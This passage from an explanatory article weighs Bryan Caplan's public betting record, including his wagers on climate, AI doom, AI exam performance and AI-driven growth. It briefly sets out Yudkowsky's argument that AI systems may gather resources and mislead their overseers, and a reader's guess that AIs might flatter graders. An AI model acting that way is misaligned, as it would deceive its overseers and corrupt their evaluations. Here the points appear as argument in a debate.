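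So the streak is good evidence that Caplan's bets were safe, but it can't show whether that was because he predicts better than most people or because he chose opponents who were badly wrong. Still, an even-money bet with a 90% chance of winning gains an average of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = $80 on a $100 stake. In a comment on Caplan (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI who made his own bet with Caplan that year, warned other readers against being too clever about the record: "Bryan wins a lot of bets. It means something important."

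### The odds and the missing bets

A tally counts every win equally, but the terms of the bets varied enormously. The table lists some of Caplan's bets by the chance of winning he needed to break even.

| What Caplan bet on | He risked | He could win | Break-even chance | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ron Paul will not become president | $200 | $1 | 99.5% | Won |
| US inflation will not exceed 5% by the end of 2015 | $100 | $3 | 97% | Won |
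| Elizabeth Warren will not be elected president | $100 | $50 | 67% | Won |
| No large country will leave the EU before 2020 | $100 | $100 | 50% | Won |
| *Climate Shock* will not change his mind | $250 | $500 | 33% | Won |
| Global temperatures will barely rise | $333.33 | $1,000 | 25% | Pending |
| US unemployment will fall below 5% by September 2033 | $1 | $10 | 9% | Won |

Almost anyone could have won the two bets at the top of the table, which earned Caplan a total of $4 for risking $300. A reader of *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* (2021) who had worked at a hedge fund warned that bets on the status quo bring small, steady gains until one loss wipes them out. That is true of bets like these two, but not of the even-money bets, where a loss cancels only one win of the same size.

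A perfect record may be a sign of too much caution. A reader of the EU post argued that 50 wins and 10 losses would be better than 20 wins and none. With equal stakes at even money, the first record earns 40 stakes and the second earns 20. Another reader had already defended the win count, saying that Caplan is trying to expose overconfidence, not to make money. That's reasonable, but a bettor protecting a streak has a reason to avoid close questions. Caplan wrote that he had spent "far too much time wondering if I could salvage my perfect betting record" during Britain's long departure from the EU, and that he would remember this before betting again.

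That makes the bets he refused important, and a commenter on Gelman's blog noted that Caplan had never said how many there were. Suppose someone gets 100 offers, accepts the 23 that look safest and wins them all. They are clearly skilled at recognizing easy questions. But the 23 wins don't show how well they would have done on the other 77, and a reader who wants their opinion on a hard question needs to know that. The Bettor's Oath limits this problem for claims Caplan makes himself, but it doesn't oblige him to bet on other people's claims.

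The writers whose praise of European labor markets prompted the unemployment bet refused to bet with Caplan, even when he offered them a one-point head start. Sumner said he never bet against Caplan because their views were so similar. The record therefore leaves out people who agree with Caplan and many careful people who disagree. It includes only people confident enough to accept his terms, who are probably easier to beat than the average critic.

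### The climate bet

Caplan's most likely loss outside AI is a bet he made in June 2014 with Yoram Bauman, an economist and stand-up comedian. Caplan wins if the average global temperature in 2015–2029 is no more than 0.05°C above the average for 2000–2014. He had asked for odds of 2 to 1, but Bauman gave him 3 to 1, so Caplan risked $333.33 to win $1,000. At those odds, he needed only a 25% chance that warming would more or less stop to break even on average.

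The warming didn't stop. The bet's threshold is 0.68°C above the twentieth-century average, and 2015–2025 averaged 1.01°C above it. For Caplan to win, the last four years would have to average about (15 × 0.68 − 11 × 1.01)/4 = −0.23°C, or −0.25°C using unrounded figures, which is about 1.25°C colder than the previous eleven.

By January 2020, according to a reader of EconLog, Caplan had indicated he expected to lose. A reader of Bet On It thought Caplan should concede immediately, and was more disappointed that Caplan still believed he had been right in spirit. If that was his view, it conflicts with the oath's rule against such protests.

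A loss would do little to weaken the statistical case for his record, since the chance of losing at most one of 24 coin flips is about 1 in 670,000. It would reveal more about his method, because "bet on the status quo" is ambiguous when something has been changing steadily. On gasoline, Caplan expected a price spike to give way to the long-run trend. The long-run trend in temperature was upward, so following the same rule would have meant ignoring the slower warming of the years before 2014.

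## The wagers on AI

AI is another subject on which the status quo and the trend support different predictions. Caplan has made at least five bets on it, and all still seem to be open. In the table, "nonaligned AI" means AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend and do not control.

| Opponent | Date of the bet | Caplan loses if | He risked | He could win |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | January 2017 | Nonaligned AI ends the world before 2030 | $100 | $100 |
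| Matthew Barnett | January 2023 | An AI gets A's on five of six Caplan exams by 30 January 2029 | $500 | $500 |
| Matthew Barnett | July 2023 | World output rises more than 30% above its previous peak in one year before 2043 | $2,000 | $500 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Around the start of 2025 | World output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it, by the end of 2044 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
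| Greg Colbourn | April 2026 | Nonaligned AI ends the world before 2030 | $250 | $250 |

### Yudkowsky's plan for Caplan's record

The bet with Yudkowsky grew out of an exchange on Econlib. Caplan had asked people who worry about one possible disaster why they don't worry about all the others. In March 2016 he published a reply in which Yudkowsky asked him which of three claims he denied. The first was that an intelligent system can pursue almost any goal, so intelligence alone won't make it kind. The second was that nearly any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and mislead the people in charge of it, so it can harm them without hating them. The third was that AI might improve very fast, or end up far more capable than people. Yudkowsky concluded that advanced AI would be dangerous by default.

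Yudkowsky granted that technology had long been good for humanity, but called this a "surface generalization" that knowledge of causes should override. If telescopes showed an asteroid heading for Earth, centuries of rising living standards would be no reason to expect it to miss.

This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a long run of good outcomes as a law of nature. But nobody in 2016 could calculate what a future AI would do the way astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit. Yudkowsky admitted that the danger shouldn't feel as clear to most other people as it did to him. People who trust the causal story less should give more weight to the base rate. One commenter rejected all three claims for real systems, arguing that AIs built by people would not pursue a goal in Yudkowsky's sense and that rapid progress would soon peter out.

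In a 2023 Guardian interview, *This economist won every bet he made on the future*, Caplan described the pessimists as believing that an AI able to improve itself would instantly become infinitely intelligent. He objected that nothing else has ever been infinite. But an AI much more capable than people would be enough for Yudkowsky's 2016 argument.

By then they had been betting on the question for six years. When Caplan (2017) announced the bet in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he wrote that many people in Yudkowsky's position would have dismissed him, but that Yudkowsky was impressed by his perfect record. Yudkowsky wrote the terms and had Caplan promise to mention that Yudkowsky would much rather the world survived and was "trying to exploit Bryan's amazing bet-winning abilities" to that end.

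This was presumably at least half a joke, since picking a safe bet doesn't change the odds of the event. Yudkowsky could more reasonably have taken Caplan's acceptance as slight evidence that the world would survive, but Caplan had a good reason to accept the bet regardless of how great he thought the danger was.

### The price of a prepaid bet

Nobody can collect on an ordinary bet that the world will end, so Caplan and Yudkowsky made a prepaid bet on whether AI would kill everyone. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, so that Yudkowsky could spend the money before the world ended. If there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

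The bet is therefore a loan that Yudkowsky repays only if the world survives. Because the inflation-adjusted repayment is double the loan after 13 years, the real interest rate is about 5.5% a year (2^(1/13) − 1).

This price can be used to estimate how likely Yudkowsky thought the end of the world was, if he judged the bet only by its average return. Suppose someone discounts future money at 2% a year after inflation, so that $100 in 2017 is worth as much to them as $129 in 2030, provided they live to spend it. If *p* is the chance that AI ends the world first, taking Caplan's money costs them an average of 200 × (1 − *p*) dollars in 2030. This is less than $129 if *p* is more than about 35%. By this reasoning, Yudkowsky would have thought in 2017 that the world had at least a one-in-three chance of ending by 2030.

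The reasoning fails if the person can borrow at 2%. They would owe a bank $129 in 2030 instead of $200 to Caplan, and they wouldn't have to repay the bank either if everyone was dead. The bank loan is therefore better whether the chance of doom is 1% or 99%. Raising the price of the bet doesn't help, because a pessimist would still go to the bank first. The 35% figure applies only to someone who has no cheaper way to get the money. That may describe many people, since few lenders offer 13-year loans at 2% above inflation with no collateral and no payments until the end.

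The chance of doom also matters little on Caplan's side. If he had kept the $100 invested until 2030, the end of the world would have wiped out that investment too. He only had to compare Yudkowsky's promise with his other investments, allowing for the risk that Yudkowsky wouldn't pay. Caplan himself called the bet primarily one that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, and said he would happily have included every other cause of the world's end, since he couldn't collect in those cases either. Someone much more worried about AI could have taken his side, as long as they were going to save the money anyway.

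### Whether a sincere pessimist would borrow

More than nine years passed before anyone else took the same bet with Caplan. On 21 April 2026, Caplan announced that he had paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, whose name he spelled "Colburn". In return, Colbourn must pay him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on 1 January 2030. Colbourn supports PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI.

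The price is much higher this time, since doubling in about 3.7 years means a real interest rate of about 21% a year. For someone who discounts at 2% and has no other source of money, the bet pays only if the chance of doom by 2030 is above about 46%. That is roughly 15% a year, compared with about 3% on Yudkowsky's terms. Caplan therefore thought this bet a far better deal for him than the first. But he added that AI had progressed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, so pessimists should think his defeat more foreseeable than before.

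In the same post, Caplan wrote that he had never met an AI "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, which he thought anyone who took the view seriously would obviously do. One of his readers followed the same reasoning and wondered why the pessimists weren't betting him much more money.

Caplan is right that someone who comes to believe the world may end soon has less reason to save and more reason to borrow. How much more depends on how likely they think it is. A person who puts the chance at 20% has an 80% chance of living on with the debt, and would be foolish to ruin themselves over it. Massive borrowing makes sense only for people who are close to certain and expect the end soon. Even they would need a steady income or collateral to borrow from most lenders, and would have to start repaying the next month.

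Many people who worry about AI also have a better use for borrowed money. Cowen has challenged them to turn their fears into investment advice. Yglesias (2026) replied in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that most of the advice he had heard from such people was bullish, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia. They expect AI to become enormously powerful and think this has some chance of killing everyone, and for an investor the first belief matters more than the second. This explains why they might buy shares rather than take expensive holidays, but not why someone nearly sure of doom by 2030 would keep saving for retirement.

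Colbourn is a partial counterexample to Caplan's claim. In 2024 he made a much larger bet of the same kind with someone else, who gave €10,000 to PauseAI. Colbourn owes €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027. He said at the time that he would go as high as $250,000, that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was small and irregular, and that he already had a loan secured on cryptocurrency.

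But Colbourn wanted to spend the money on preventing the disaster rather than on enjoying his final years, and to show publicly that he meant what he said. He also expected his investments to more than double if the world survived, which would cover the repayment. This makes it hard to infer a probability from the bets he accepts, but it is good evidence that he is sincere. Caplan's test leaves out pessimists like him, who would rather spend borrowed money on campaigning than on themselves.

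### The exam bet

In January 2023, after Tabarrok told him that AI could already beat most of their students, Caplan gave ChatGPT the midterm exam from his labor economics course. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D, and Caplan took this as a sign that enthusiasts were showing people only the best results.

Matthew Barnett, who was studying trends in AI at the research group Epoch AI, drew the opposite conclusion. Barnett (2023) recalled in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that ten years earlier, computers usually couldn't give a coherent answer to an economics question, let alone a correct one. He thought getting from there to a D in a decade was amazing progress. He challenged Caplan to a bet, and Caplan accepted.

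Caplan (2023) gave the terms in *AI Bet!* By 30 January 2029, he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. It gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades the answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five. Each man staked $500, and Barnett paid his share in advance. If Barnett thinks that an exam was flawed or that Caplan graded it unfairly, he can appeal to Tabarrok, who may replace the exam with an older one.

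Caplan argued from a base rate. He wrote that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, but he didn't explain where the figure came from. He thought the excitement over AI looked more like mass hysteria than a sensible reaction.

OpenAI released GPT-4 two months later. Barnett gave it the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed, graded the answers as strictly as he could, and gave them a 66, above the 60 needed for an A. He was pleased but not sure that GPT-4 itself was good enough to win the bet. One of Caplan's readers then ran the exam again, and Caplan graded it 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class.

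Caplan at first suspected that GPT-4 had learned the answers from his blog, although friends who knew the field told him it hadn't. He then gave it an exam from a new course with no earlier exams. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest in the class. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan (2023) compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who would not believe in the resurrection until he had touched the wounds.

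Some readers objected that the exam partly tested agreement with Caplan. GPT-4, for instance, lost points for not saying that the real purpose of a universal basic income experiment would be to convince the policy's supporters that it is misguided. One reader wondered whether later AIs would do well by learning to flatter the grader. If so, an A would be somewhat weaker evidence that an AI understood economics, but Barnett would still win the bet.

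"Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote after the first A. He would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in 2026, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. If the exams are independent, an AI with a 50% chance of an A on each has a 7/64 chance, or about 11%, of getting at least five A's out of six. On Caplan's original view, an even-money bet was therefore excellent for him. After grading GPT-4, he put his own chance of winning at 10% to 15%, about the chance his original view had given his opponent three months earlier.

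He said he wasn't conceding because of that remaining chance, and remarked that inflation was also reducing the value of what he would have to repay. He seems to have overestimated his chance of winning. His estimate fits an AI with about a 90% chance of an A on each exam, which would fall short of five A's about 11% of the time. GPT-4 may already have been that good, and Barnett had almost six years to pick a better AI.

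One reader had warned Caplan about base rates when he announced the bet. The reader wrote that someone who always predicts that a new technology will disappoint will be right at least 95% of the time, but will "miss every transformative technology until it's too obvious to ignore."

This is a good objection to using the base rate alone, but a 95% base rate allows exceptions, and someone who bet against every new technology at even odds could still make money. Caplan's more specific mistake was to apply the figure to a different question. Most new technologies may well disappoint investors and customers, but Barnett was betting that software that had gone from near-gibberish to a D in ten years would reach an A in another six. AI's past test scores would have been a closer comparison, and they had been rising.

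Neither man seems to have announced a settlement. In July 2023 Caplan wrote that Barnett seemed likely to beat him. The bet was still open in February 2025, when a market on the forecasting site Manifold gave Caplan a 7% chance. The market was listed beside another question on the site, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4. Caplan could give one of them the six exams at any time, but he doesn't have to until January 2029, and his record formally remains perfect until the bet is settled.

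### Two bets on growth

GPT-4 changed Caplan's mind more about AI's abilities than about its economic effects. He told The Guardian that he now expected those effects to be larger and to come sooner. But he had expected so little before that they could be ten times larger and still not be huge. He said the telephone dates from the 1870s but took about 80 years to provide reliable calls to Europe.

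Barnett disagreed about this too. He argued that companies can manufacture chips much faster than people can raise children, and can copy software cheaply, so the number of AI workers could grow quickly and speed up the economy. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan (2023) announced a second bet with him. Barnett wins if world output in any year before 2043 is more than 30% above its previous yearly peak. Barnett risked $500 to win $2,000, so he needs a 20% chance of winning to break even. They set both stakes in shares of the S&P 500 stock index as of July 2023, because $2,000 would be trivial in a world as rich as the one Barnett expects.

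Caplan replied that any technology faces hundreds of real-life bottlenecks, the worst of them, in his view, political. He asked how world output could "more than double in a year" when it takes a decade to collect building permits. Barnett needs growth of only 30%, however, though that is still far above anything on record. A reader added that countries that kept their restrictions might lose out to those that didn't. At the end of 2024, 37 forecasters in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* gave Caplan an 84% chance of winning. That left Barnett with 16%, a little less than he needs to break even.

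Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for better or worse. Caplan calls their wager the "Feast-or-Famine" bet. It runs from the end of 2024 through 2044, so they probably agreed on it around the start of 2025. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any of those years is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even on average if his chance of winning is about 17%.

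To quadruple in twenty years, the world economy would have to grow about 7.2% a year (4^(1/20) − 1). At 3%, close to its recent pace, it would reach only 1.8 times its starting size. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period.

Caplan could win one of his growth bets and lose the other. Steady growth of 8% a year would more than quadruple output by 2044 without a single year of 30% growth, so he would beat Barnett and lose to Karnofsky. If growth reached 30% in one year and then returned to normal, he would lose to Barnett and beat Karnofsky.

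The "famine" half of the bet also covers disasters not caused by AI, such as a nuclear war that halved world output. If either man dies before the bet is over, no money changes hands, although a backup judge will still name a winner. Karnofsky can therefore collect only if both men survive the disaster, whereas Yudkowsky and Colbourn already have their money.

Caplan is the judge, as he was in the *Climate Shock* bet. Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it merely "plausible" that output crossed one of the two lines, which gives Karnofsky some protection. Caplan also promised to count production that official statistics might miss, such as things AIs build in space for their own purposes.

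Other people have since made a similar bet that doesn't rely on one side's judgment. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, American output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. Their break-even probability is 20%, the same as Barnett's. The two sides will settle the bet on official figures, with a neutral arbiter for disputes. This makes the result much harder to dispute, but a boom in production that the official figures missed would not count.
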